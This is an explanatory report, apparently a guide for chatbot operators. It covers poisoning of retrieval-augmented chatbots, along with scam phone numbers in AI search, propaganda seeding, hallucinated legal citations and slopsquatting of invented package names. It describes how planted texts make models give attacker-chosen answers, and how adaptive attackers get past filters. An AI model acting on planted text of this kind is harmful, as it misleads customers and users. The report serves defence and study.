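| Policy pages | Two employees, with the manager's approval | Yes |
| Product sheets | Manufacturers | No, but good for sizes and materials |
| Shared drive | All staff, and anyone whose old account still works | Only one folder that the manager controls |
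| Support tickets | Customers and staff | No |
| Reviews and forum posts | Anyone with an account | No, but useful for opinions on comfort |
| Saved chatbot memory | Anyone who chats | No |
| Public web | Anyone | No |

Support tickets are easy to trust too much because they sit in the shop's own system, even though customers write much of the text. A customer who writes "your colleague told me I have 60 days" has put that sentence into the company's records. Tickets can also mislead the chatbot even when nobody intends it. An employee may once have let a bereaved customer return a sofa late, and the chatbot may present that favour as the rule.

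Some chatbots save notes from one conversation for use in later ones. If the shop keeps all customers' notes together, one customer can tell the chatbot that the limit is 60 days and another may later get that answer. Xu and colleagues list several attacks of this kind on AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. The planted records affect what the agent later retrieves, plans or does. The simplest precaution is to keep each customer's notes separate and never use them as a source for the shop's terms.

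### The two conditions a planted text must meet

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a planted text to succeed. The search has to retrieve it for the attacker's target question, and the model has to give the false answer after reading it. A review that says "sofas can go back within 60 days" could meet both, because it is about returning sofas and states a figure.

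Their experiments show why one condition is not enough. When texts were easy for the search to find but contained no false answer, the model gave the attacker's answer to only 2 to 6 per cent of the questions. Texts that argued for the false answer, with nothing added to help the search find them, succeeded on 57 and 69 per cent of the questions in two tests and on every question in a third, where the search retrieved nearly all of these texts anyway. A plain false statement on the right subject can therefore be enough, so an operator should not assume that the attack requires skill.

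The shop can defend against either condition, by keeping the text out of the search or by limiting how much one retrieved passage affects the answer.

### From five planted texts to one

Zou and colleagues simulated an attack using three public question sets, each with a collection of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. For each of 100 questions per set, they picked a wrong answer and planted five texts in the collection. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97, 99 and 91 per cent of the questions in the three sets. The attacker could not read the collection or use the model, and in this version of the attack knew nothing about the search software either. Seven other models did about as badly.

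Millions of legitimate texts gave almost no protection, because the system retrieved only five passages per question, and in most cases nearly all five were planted. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more passages, since the model then received some legitimate ones too.

Later tests better show what happens when honest passages are present. In *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5-turbo answered from 50 passages, with five planted texts per question in the collection. The attack still succeeded on 64 to 87 per cent of the questions. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models with one planted text among ten passages. The planted text, written by the method of Zou and colleagues, produced the wrong answer 32 to 61 per cent of the time. One planted passage in ten is much less effective than five in five, but it is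 still a serious problem.

Researchers have also looked for texts that work better alone. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, kept that limit and wrote documents that present the false answer as a recent change to an accepted fact. Such a document could be hard to spot in a shop's collection, because shop policies do change. They tested 100 questions from each of the same three sets on four small models, retrieving five passages per question.

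| Question set | Honest passages in the collection | Planted documents | Success across the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 100 | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 100 | 74–80% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 100 | 61–63% |

With the same limit of one document, the original method of Zou and colleagues managed 22 to 46 per cent.

But the collections were tiny. In the first test, nearly half of the documents were planted, although each targeted a different question. The attack succeeded least often in the largest collection, though the questions there were also different. Lu and colleagues warn that the results do not measure performance on the full collections of millions of texts. They also say they tested no defences, assumed the attacker knew the question, ran each main test once, and could not guarantee that the competing methods faced the same questions.

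The figures are also noisy. Two runs on Natural Questions with apparently identical settings had success rates of 88 and 71 per cent. That gap is larger than the method's lead over its closest rival in any of the tests. The study is good evidence that one planted document can be enough, but only weak evidence of how often that would happen in a real system.

The assumption that an attacker knows the question is realistic for a shop, since anyone can guess that customers will ask about returns. Many attacks do not require this knowledge. Of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 31 examined attacks meant to have a broad effect, such as changing the answers to a family of future questions or extracting private records. Only two of the 56 defence studies addressed such broad attacks.

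### False customer-service numbers

The clearest harm outside the laboratory comes from fraudsters who post false telephone numbers online. The Washington Post's *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes how Alex Rivlin tried to book a shuttle to a Royal Caribbean cruise ship by calling a number that he said Google's AI Overview had highlighted. The person who answered knew the prices and pick-up points in Venice, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768. When two suspicious charges appeared the next day, he cancelled his card and got the charges reversed.

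The newspaper's columnist then found Google and ChatGPT giving the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. In this type of fraud, criminals usually post their own number on review sites and message boards and claim it belongs to a well-known company. If enough pages repeat it, search software may treat it as the real one. Google said it had acted on several of the examples and was working on "rarer queries like these". OpenAI said many of the pages ChatGPT had cited seemed to be gone, but that its answers could take time to reflect this.

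This case has a named victim, a payment and a phone number that a reporter could look up independently, but it does not show how common the fraud is. Android Authority describes a Reddit user's similar complaint about a number for Southwest Airlines, and Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) repeats a warning from *Wired*, but neither gives a count. The fraud is older than AI search, so some victims might have found the same number in ordinary search results.

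A fake phone number planted online can harm a shop even if its own chatbot never searches the web, because its customers use Google. The shop should publish its real number prominently and search for it from time to time, though that will not always help. Royal Caribbean says it lists its number on its websites, apps and invoices, but Rivlin had looked in the app and couldn't find it.

### A demonstration with hot dogs

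According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain put a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then described him as a talented hot dog eater. The Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* presents the experiment as a test of how easily a person or a business could get these AI search tools to spread lies.

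Nobody lost anything, and the subject was a joke. But Germain's case proves that a single page written by the person it benefits can be enough to change the answers of a commercial product, not just a researcher's test system. It is weaker evidence about ordinary questions. Gizmodo points out that Google's figures for searches on this topic are a flat line, so Germain had practically no competition.

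### Networks of propaganda sites

Governments have more money than a reporter and stronger reasons to plant text. In early 2025 the monitoring organisation NewsGuard reported that a Russian network called Pravda was filling the internet with the Kremlin's claims so that language models would repeat them. Whether this works is disputed, and later studies have reached very different figures.

The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or strengthened the claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Another 31 per cent used the claims without mentioning their source, and 52 per cent rebutted them. In one answer, a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials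 were involved in cryptocurrency mining at state power stations, and cited the foundation.

For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of 128 answers.

Two other investigations were more reassuring. NPR and NewsGuard built questions from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and passed them on uncritically less often than search engines did. AI summaries above search results did worse. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe their study, published in December, which found that leading chatbots repeat and cite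 Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

Greene and Shapiro think that earlier audits exaggerated the problem mainly because they asked too few questions. But a small sample does not explain GDI's figure by itself, since 128 independent answers would normally put the estimate within about eight percentage points of the true rate. The choice of questions matters more. Both results can be right, because GDI looked for subjects on which propaganda had little competition, while Greene and Shapiro also asked general questions about Ukraine, on which the chatbots repeated propaganda least.

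All four studies examined what chatbots write, and none of the reported results measures whether readers believed an answer or acted on it. The results are evidence that planted text can influence chatbots' answers, but they don't confirm that it caused harm.

### Questions with few good sources

Planted text seems to work best on subjects about which little else has been written, as with GDI's subjects, Germain's hot dogs and Google's "rarer queries". Models may also be most likely to hallucinate on these subjects. Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts more errors about facts that are rare in the training text, and a fact that few pages mention is likely to be rare there too.

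The evidence for the first half of this claim is fairly good. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, the attack weakened as the model received more honest passages for the same questions. The difference between GDI's results and those of Greene and Shapiro also supports it, although the two studies used different questions and methods, and probably different models.

The claim that the same questions are exposed to both weaknesses is an inference. Researchers could test it by taking a fixed set of questions, removing the genuine pages a few at a time, and recording the model's false answers with and without a planted page, but none of these studies did so.

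Joren and colleagues found that models are less likely to decline to answer when they are given documents, so a single planted page may lead a chatbot to give a confident false answer when it would otherwise have replied "I don't know". The attacker also chooses the error. A fraudster can plant their own telephone number, whereas a number invented by the model would probably go unanswered.

This suggests a simple precaution: the furniture shop could write approved answers to the questions its documents do not cover. Its test of the chatbot has already produced a list of them, such as whether the Alder sofa fits through a 70-centimetre door. If the only text on the subject is a customer's review, that review will probably decide the answer. Someone at the shop can measure the sofa and write two approved sentences. The chatbot is then less likely to guess, and the review is no longer its only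 source.

### Restricting who may write

The most direct defence is to keep untrusted text out of the search. For questions about returns, warranties and refunds, the shop can have the software search only the approved policy pages. The review about 60 days then fails the first of the two conditions, however persuasive it is.

Researchers have paid little attention to defending the collection itself. Xu and colleagues count 42 studies of attacks that plant material before retrieval, but only four of defences that work mainly on the collection. Controlling who may edit a file is ordinary computer security, so there may be little new in it to publish. The small number of studies does not mean that such defences fail.

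Without reviews, the chatbot has little to offer a customer who asks whether the Alder is comfortable for tall people. The shop could keep the reviews in a separate collection, search them only for questions of opinion, and have the chatbot present the result as one customer's view. An attacker who knows this will target policy questions that sound like questions of opinion. For example, "Do customers find returns easy?" might bring up the review about 60 days. The shop should therefore instruct the chatbot not to quote any policy from a review, and include such questions in its test.

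Even a search company can restrict sources for some questions. Two search specialists told The Washington Post that Google has databases of checked information about businesses and should take telephone numbers only from there. For propaganda, GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites to exclude. A list of permitted sources is safer, because an attacker can open a new site that is not yet on the excluded list. But nobody could list permitted sources for every question people ask a search engine.

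Neither kind of restriction stops a dishonest employee who is allowed to edit the returns page. Requiring the manager to approve each change does stop them, unless the manager and the employee work together.

### Recording where each passage came from

Provenance is the record of a text's source, the account that submitted it, when it arrived and who approved it. If every passage is stored with this record, the software can rank approved pages above unapproved ones or ignore text from accounts opened in the last week. When the chatbot's operator discovers a planted text, they can find and remove everything else from the same account. They can also trace a false answer back to its source.

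The shop's own software has to create the record when the text enters the collection. An attacker can fake a date or an author's name inside the document, for example by writing "Updated by head office, November 2026" at the top of a review. The defence in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does not rely on timestamps or search rankings, because attackers can manipulate both.

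Recording provenance takes storage and some programming, and can reduce accuracy only if the software uses the records to ignore passages. It is a good defence against the method of Lu and colleagues, whose planted documents attribute the false answer to a list of supposed authorities. A review may name three consumer organisations, but the record will still show that it arrived on Tuesday from a new customer account. Provenance cannot establish that a text is true, since a wrong figure typed by the manager will also be recorded as coming from a trusted source.

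### Filtering the retrieved passages

When a chatbot has to search text from strangers, software can try to remove planted passages before they reach the model. Simple filters do badly. Zou and colleagues tried rewording the questions and looking for unnatural text, and neither was enough. Bin Munir and colleagues explain that planted passages written by a language model are often more fluent than genuine web pages.

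Their own filter, TRIS, has three checks:

1. A second embedding model groups the passages, and the software keeps only the largest group.
2. The software looks for traces that the usual attack leaves in the wording.
3. A language model judges whether each passage contradicts what the model already knows.

The default setting uses the first two checks. In the three question sets, they reduced the attack's success rate from 67, 87 and 64 per cent to 3, 14 and 4 per cent, and added only about 12 milliseconds. Accuracy under attack with these checks was 74, 58 and 76 per cent, compared with 76, 74 and 82 per cent for an unprotected system not under attack.

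The attack succeeded much more often when the attacker knew about the filter and reworded the planted texts. The second check caught almost nothing, and the attack succeeded on 32 per cent of the Natural Questions set and 44 per cent of HotpotQA. Turning on the third check for every question cut the Natural Questions figure to 15 per cent and raised accuracy from 43 to 61 per cent, but it added 16 to 19 seconds to each answer, and few customers would wait that long. Bin Munir and colleagues did not test attackers who know which embedding model the filter uses.

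The third check also compares passages with what the model learned in training, so it cannot help with subjects the training did not cover. On ten questions about events after the training, it removed nothing. Bin Munir and colleagues designed it to keep any passage it cannot judge, which is sensible because it would otherwise remove honest news. But the training is unlikely to have covered this shop's returns limit, so the check would probably do little against the review about 60 days. The first check also needs plenty of passages to group, and when the system retrieved only five, the attack succeeded 85 to 93 per cent of the time.

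Quan and colleagues' filter, RAGSentinel, uses a separate open model to read the question alone and then with each passage in turn. It measures how each passage changes the model's internal activity and removes the passages whose effect differs most from the majority's. When one passage in ten was planted, attacks succeeded 3 to 11 per cent of the time, compared with 24 to 65 per cent without a defence. When there was no attack, the filter reduced accuracy by 0 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model and the questions.

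It also held up fairly well against attackers who knew its design, whose success rate on HotpotQA rose to at most 11 per cent. But these attackers could not test their texts on the separate model. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that defending against attackers who can do so remains an open problem, so an operator would be wise not to publicise which model it uses.

### Answering from each passage separately

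Ordinary RAG gives the model all ten retrieved passages at once, so a single persuasive one can change the whole answer. RobustRAG, a method from Xiang and colleagues, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. One planted passage can then spoil only one of the ten answers.

The simplest way to combine the model's answers from each passage is a majority vote. Suppose the chatbot retrieves ten passages about returning sofas, and one is planted. Six of the nine genuine passages give a limit of 30 days, one is an old page that gives 60, and two don't mention a limit, so the model abstains on those. The planted passage adds a second vote for 60 days, but the right answer, 30 days, still wins by six votes to two.

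Now suppose that five of the top ten passages are planted. They have pushed out four more honest passages, leaving five. If all five honest passages give 30 days, the vote is five to five, and the result depends on how the software breaks ties. If only three of them mention the limit, 60 days wins by five votes to three.

The right answer is safe if its lead among the honest passages is greater than the number of planted passages. With one planted passage, a lead of two is enough. With five planted passages, the lead can be at most five, so no guarantee is possible. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the useful honest passages must outnumber the planted ones, because otherwise even a person could not find the right answer from the passages alone.

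Outdated pages make the attacker's job easier. If five of the nine honest passages give the current limit and four are copies of last year's page, a single planted passage repeating last year's limit produces a tie. Removing old pages therefore protects against attackers as well as honest mistakes.

Voting also needs passages that are independent of each other. A propaganda network that publishes one story on eight sites gets eight votes. If the software can identify each site's owner, counting one vote per owner would be better than counting one per page.

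Real answers rarely match word for word, so one version of RobustRAG counts how many answers contain each keyword and drops the rare keywords. The model then writes the final reply from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. This works best for short answers. It could also drop an exception that only one passage mentions, such as the rule about made-to-order sofas, and the customer would then get a well-supported but incomplete answer.

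The method also has trouble with questions that need facts from two pages, because the model reads each page separately. The software can put passages into groups, but a group fails if any passage in it is planted. Ten passages in pairs make five groups, and three planted passages could spoil three of those groups.

Quan and colleagues compared several defences when one passage in ten was planted. The table gives their accuracy figures for the open model Llama 3.1 8B and the average time per question. HotpotQA is a set of questions that often need more than one page to answer. TrustRAG is a rival method that scores how far to trust each passage.

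| Method | Natural Questions: right when nobody attacks | Natural Questions: attack succeeds | HotpotQA: right when nobody attacks | HotpotQA: attack succeeds | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78% | 38% | 76% | 51% | 0.5 |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 6% | 55% | 23% | 2.4–3.6 |
| TrustRAG | 81% | 9% | 71% | 19% | 2.5–2.8 |
| RAGSentinel | 71% | 3% | 61% | 6% | 0.9–1.2 |

RAGSentinel stopped the most attacks, but TrustRAG answered more questions correctly when there was no attack. A shop that rarely faces attacks might reasonably prefer TrustRAG, because RAGSentinel's lower accuracy would affect its everyday answers, while the extra protection would help only occasionally.

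Such comparisons depend on how carefully researchers set up the competing methods. Bin Munir and colleagues first measured RobustRAG's accuracy on HotpotQA under attack at 5 per cent. With a different threshold for keeping keywords, it reached 67 per cent, although on only 30 questions. They withdrew any claim that their filter stopped more attacks than a well-tuned RobustRAG, and noted that they had tested a simplified version of RobustRAG.

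### What a certified bound guarantees

Most defences have been tested only against particular attacks. A certified bound is proven to hold for every possible attack within a stated limit. For RobustRAG, the limit is the number of planted passages. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the whole system, writes anything in those passages and places them anywhere in the ranking.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71 per cent correctly when it was not under attack, compared with 69 per cent for an ordinary RAG system. For 38 per cent of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that RobustRAG would still be right whatever a single planted passage among ten contained. The ordinary system had no such guarantee for any question. RobustRAG may still answer the remaining questions correctly under attack. In tests, known attacks that had succeeded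 over 90 per cent of the time against ordinary RAG succeeded about 10 per cent of the time against RobustRAG.

The researchers needed to know the right answer and which passages were planted to calculate the guarantee. They knew both in a test, but a shop would not know them for a live question, so its chatbot could not tell a customer that a particular answer is certified. The 38 per cent figure also applies only to one set of questions and one limit, so a shop would have to repeat the calculation on its own questions.

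RAGSentinel also has a proof, but the proof rests on more assumptions. Planted passages must be in the minority, and their effect on the separate model's internal activity must differ enough from that of genuine ones. Quan and colleagues do not claim that every false passage meets the second condition. In their tests, attacks succeeded less than 14 per cent of the time when two of ten passages were planted, but with about four or more, attacks succeeded more often than the system answered correctly.

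The limit on planted passages is also the hardest assumption for an operator to justify. Xiang and colleagues argue that one planted passage in ten is realistic for web search, since an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. But if a furniture shop lets anyone post reviews, one customer can post six. The shop may also have only one page that states the returns limit, so two reviews stating a different limit would outvote it. The shop should answer questions about returns from that page alone and leave voting to systems with many independent sources.

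## Checking citations, package names and other references

A model can cite a source that nobody wrote even when its document collection contains no planted text. An invented court decision, academic paper, software package, interface function or web address should be easier to catch than an invented returns limit because anyone can look it up, but many people don't. Some invented references have entered databases and search results, and an attacker can turn an invented package name or web address into a real one.

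### Mata v. Avianca

In June 2023 P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, sanctioned two lawyers and imposed a $5,000 penalty for filing a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from the non-profit Free Law Project, quotes Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they made false and misleading statements to the court.

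One of the invented decisions was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co.", supposedly from a federal appeals court in 2018. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that a real but unrelated Varghese case was brought against a Chinese pharmaceutical company in 2008. A lawyer who searched only for "Varghese v. China" might have found that case and stopped checking.

### What Charlotin's database counts

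Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started a public database of such court decisions in April 2025. It held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The total passed 1,300 by April 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported 1,459 in late May. It was 1,545 on 4 June, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and 2,184 on 10 October, according to Vaquill. The latest figure is 2,334, reported on 23 November in Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

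Charlotin's database includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out mere accusations, with some exceptions, and fake citations that courts missed or did not write about.

Most of the entries do not record a lawyer being punished. Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Of the lawyer entries, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. Some entries record only a warning. At least one may not involve AI. A Missouri court first suspected AI but later accepted an audit suggesting that a person had made the errors.

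The database also can't show which tools are most dangerous. The tool is unidentified in about four-fifths of the entries involving American lawyers. ChatGPT appears most often in the rest, but it may also be the tool lawyers use most.

Robert reports that the quarterly number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. Some of it will probably disappear as more decisions are found. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years, but the database held only about 712 when 2025 ended. Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions since then, and the counts for the latest quarters are likely to grow too.

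Charlotin does not think there are many cases, all things considered. That opinion deserves some weight because it comes from someone who also offers an automated reference checker and would gain if people were more alarmed.

### How common wrong citations are

Lawyers were already making citation errors before they had chatbots. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) summarises research on millions of American court filings from 2015 to 2025. Sobel, Liu and Park found that about 6 per cent of citations were defective each year, with no jump after ChatGPT appeared.

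This is good evidence against a large increase in invented cases up to 2025, but a smaller rise could easily go unnoticed. At a 6 per cent rate, a million citations would include 60,000 defective ones, and another thousand invented citations would raise the rate only to about 6.1 per cent. Sobel, Liu and Park also found it very hard to distinguish hallucinations from human mistakes on this scale.

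Models have not improved steadily at this task either. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the free default in ChatGPT. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name and the citation number belonged to different cases. The rate fell from around 25 per cent for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.2 per cent for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. If each citation independently had a 6.6 per cent chance of being hallucinated, a document with 15 citations would have about a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation.

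Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify. Their results don't contradict Charlotin's explanation for the fall in 2026, because the newest model they tested dates from 2025.

The errors may also be changing. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, or conceded points the client did not need to give up. The cases in such a brief are real, so looking up their names would not reveal these errors.

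### Penalties and new court rules

The largest American penalty in the database as of October came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. The fines and legal fees came to about $110,000. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' three briefs contained 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations. In December 2025, Judge Mark Clarke called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", according to the ABA Journal. After the fake cases came to light, the plaintiffs' side deleted them but left the statements of law they had supposedly supported, which the court called a coverup.

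As of June 2026, the highest amount in Canada for AI-fabricated citations was CA$31,150, which a lawyer had to pay towards the Law Society of Ontario's costs, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

Most penalties are far smaller, and a lawyer's candour can reduce them. In February the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 for filing an AI-written brief without checking it and for being less than forthcoming when the judges asked about it. The judges wrote that she would probably have got a lighter sanction if she had accepted responsibility. In June the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Vaquill quotes the Ninth Circuit as telling any lawyer who discovers such an error to alert the court and the other side immediately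 and disclose where the error came from.

Some courts have also penalised the filing itself, which hurts the client as well as the lawyer. In June 2026, Oregon's Supreme Court struck down parts of two cases over fabricated citations, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

Florida's Supreme Court went further in late May 2026 and changed the state's court rules. Filers must now verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", the UNC Law Library reports. The Fifth Circuit considered a special certification for AI use but decided against it. Florida's approach seems better because people also get citations wrong, and a rule about AI gives lawyers who didn't use it no reason to check theirs. Sobel, Liu and Park likewise argue that courts should not treat a citation error differently because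 software produced it.

### A real case with the opposite outcome

John Farris pleaded guilty in a federal drug case in Kentucky and appealed a sentence increase he received for having a leadership role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, cited *United States v. Washington* as a case in which the same appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had reversed such an increase. The case exists, and Howe gave the right name and citation number, but the court had upheld the increase in that case.

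The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) also lists three quotations in Howe's briefs that do not appear in the sources he named. The judges had become suspicious because one brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. Howe admitted that a staff member had used it to write the first draft. Howe had then worked on the draft for six hours without properly checking the citations.

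The court removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent its opinion to disciplinary authorities. It did so even though he had no disciplinary record in a 40-year career and had used a specialist tool from an established legal publisher. A new lawyer had to file fresh briefs, so Farris waited longer for a decision.

### Why the person who signs is responsible

The Sixth Circuit held that lawyers must verify the citations and claims they submit, whatever tools they use. It based this on two old duties, competence and candor to the court. A judge has no practical way to tell which sentences came from a model and cannot question the model about them. The lawyer decides whether to file the brief and can read the cited cases first.

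People who delegate work still have a duty to check it. The judges faulted Howe for leaving supervision of the AI's work to his staff. *Out-Of-State Counsel's Fake Citations Cost Oregon Atty $14K* (Keckley, 2026) reports that an Oregon lawyer had to pay about $14,000 because he failed to catch fake citations in a motion by an out-of-state lawyer he was working with. Similarly, an operator is still responsible if it blames its chatbot contractor, as Aesthetify did in Hamm.

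If the person who signs a filing does not check its citations, the other side may. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff noticed fabricated quotations in a US government lawyer's brief, and the court confirmed that they were fabricated. Someone without a lawyer may be unable to do this. In a Connecticut case listed by Charlotin, a lawyer cited three invented decisions against a self-represented opponent, and the court had to detect the fabrications.

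People who represent themselves in court file most of the known fake citations in the United States. They need to check citations as much as lawyers do, but often cannot afford Westlaw or Lexis, the two main paid databases. Free Law Project's CourtListener lets anyone look up a citation for free.

### How a fake reference enters a database

When Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata*, he attached the invented Varghese opinion to his ruling as an exhibit, with a do-not-cite watermark. Westlaw and Lexis then loaded its full text along with the ruling. They also linked the citations inside it, and the links led to more fake cases. Within a few days both companies had replaced the text with an image, which people can read but a text search cannot find.

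A retrieval system could easily present an invented case as real law when it draws on any ruling about fake citations. This can happen if the search finds the passage containing the invented case but not the one containing the judge's warning. A claim checker would then approve the model's answer. The operator can reduce the risk by adding a warning to every passage of such a ruling.

Westlaw and Lexis now put a notice at the top of decisions that discuss fake citations. Westlaw describes them as "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools", and Lexis as "unverifiable citations that may be invalid". Lexis also plans to tell readers what is wrong with each one, for example that the quotation is fictional but the case is real. Neither database is supposed to link fake citations, but both have occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation number.

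By early June 2026, Lexis had put its older notice on 889 decisions and Westlaw had marked 797, while Charlotin listed 1,058 in the United States. Different coverage and definitions may explain the gap, but an operator should not assume that an unmarked decision is free of fake citations. The notices seem to have worked for Varghese, since the UNC Law Library reports that only one other court has cited it since, as an example of the danger.

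A judge's own error is harder to contain because readers assume a court has checked its sources. In November 2025, Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order that relied on two false quotations, probably produced by AI.

Invented academic references can spread without anyone quoting them as a warning. Suppose a researcher copies one from a chatbot into a paper, and two others copy it from that paper's reference list. Someone who searches for the title will find three papers that cite it. Google Scholar also creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' references. A model that searches the web may find those mentions and repeat the reference, so its answer will appear to have good sources.

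Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, argues that the web already contains many fabricated references and that any system searching it inherits them. Tools that search a curated index of papers do much better because each result corresponds to a record of an actual paper. Tay cites a 2023 thesis in which three such tools, Scopus AI, Elicit and SciSpace, did not fabricate references.

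Publishers have told Nature that they are receiving more submissions with fabricated or inaccurate citations. Editors and readers should therefore open the cited paper itself, because a mention of it elsewhere may have been copied from the original fabricated citation.

### Invented software packages

Programmers use a single command to install packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Spracklen and colleagues were the first to measure on a large scale how often models recommend packages that do not exist. They had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2 per cent of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

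Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43 per cent came back every time and 39 per cent never did. Only 19 per cent of the invented names came from more than one model.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. The results cover 199,840 replies.

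| Model | Invented share of packages mentioned | Replies with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The open model in the group, DeepSeek, is no longer much worse than the commercial ones. But the best result is almost the same as in 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate at 3.59 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts. The models may also have seen these prompts in training, which would make the rates too low. Developers have released stronger models since April.

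Checking package names is harder than it looks. In November, Churilov corrected earlier versions of the study, and every model's rate fell by about a fifth. The largest correction concerned real packages that have two names. For example, programmers install a popular image library as "opencv-python", but their code refers to it as "cv2". Code that uses "cv2" is correct, so a checker that looks it up in the registry should not count the name as invented. A command to install "cv2" is different, because it would fetch whatever someone has published under that exact name.

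### From an invented name to an attack

An invented package name is harmless as long as nobody has registered it. The install command fails because the package does not exist, and the programmer looks for another one. If an attacker has registered the name, the same command succeeds and can run the attacker's code immediately, even if the programmer never uses the package. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

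An attacker can ask models many programming questions, collect the package names they repeatedly invent, and publish harmful packages under those names. Churilov estimates that collecting names on the scale of the study would cost only about $1,160. Anyone with an email address can register a package, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a first upload. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so one registration could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers can't register some of these names, because the registries block them or because they belong to a section that only one organisation can use.

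Researchers have shown that people install such packages. In December 2023 the security researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty package under a name that models often invented, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. An attacker could have used the same name to reach many computers, but Lanyado's package harmed nobody.

There is much less evidence of real attacks. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, 25 had been registered about six months later. One of the new packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two others were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, and some may belong to researchers who registered the names to protect people. It is also unknown whether the malware's publisher chose the name because models invent it, or whether anyone installed the package.

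Churilov also found at least 23 suggested names that had hosted malware before the test, which the registries had since removed. A model may have reproduced these names from its training text instead of making them up. They are unsafe either way, so the practical advice is the same.

Churilov's list of shared inventions was public by mistake from 30 April to 7 November 2026. In that case, 1.0 per cent of the published names acquired an owner, compared with 1.1 per cent of the unpublished ones, which suggests that attackers did not rush to use the list. However, few people may have seen it, and the main comparison had fewer than 100 published names, so it could have detected only a large effect.

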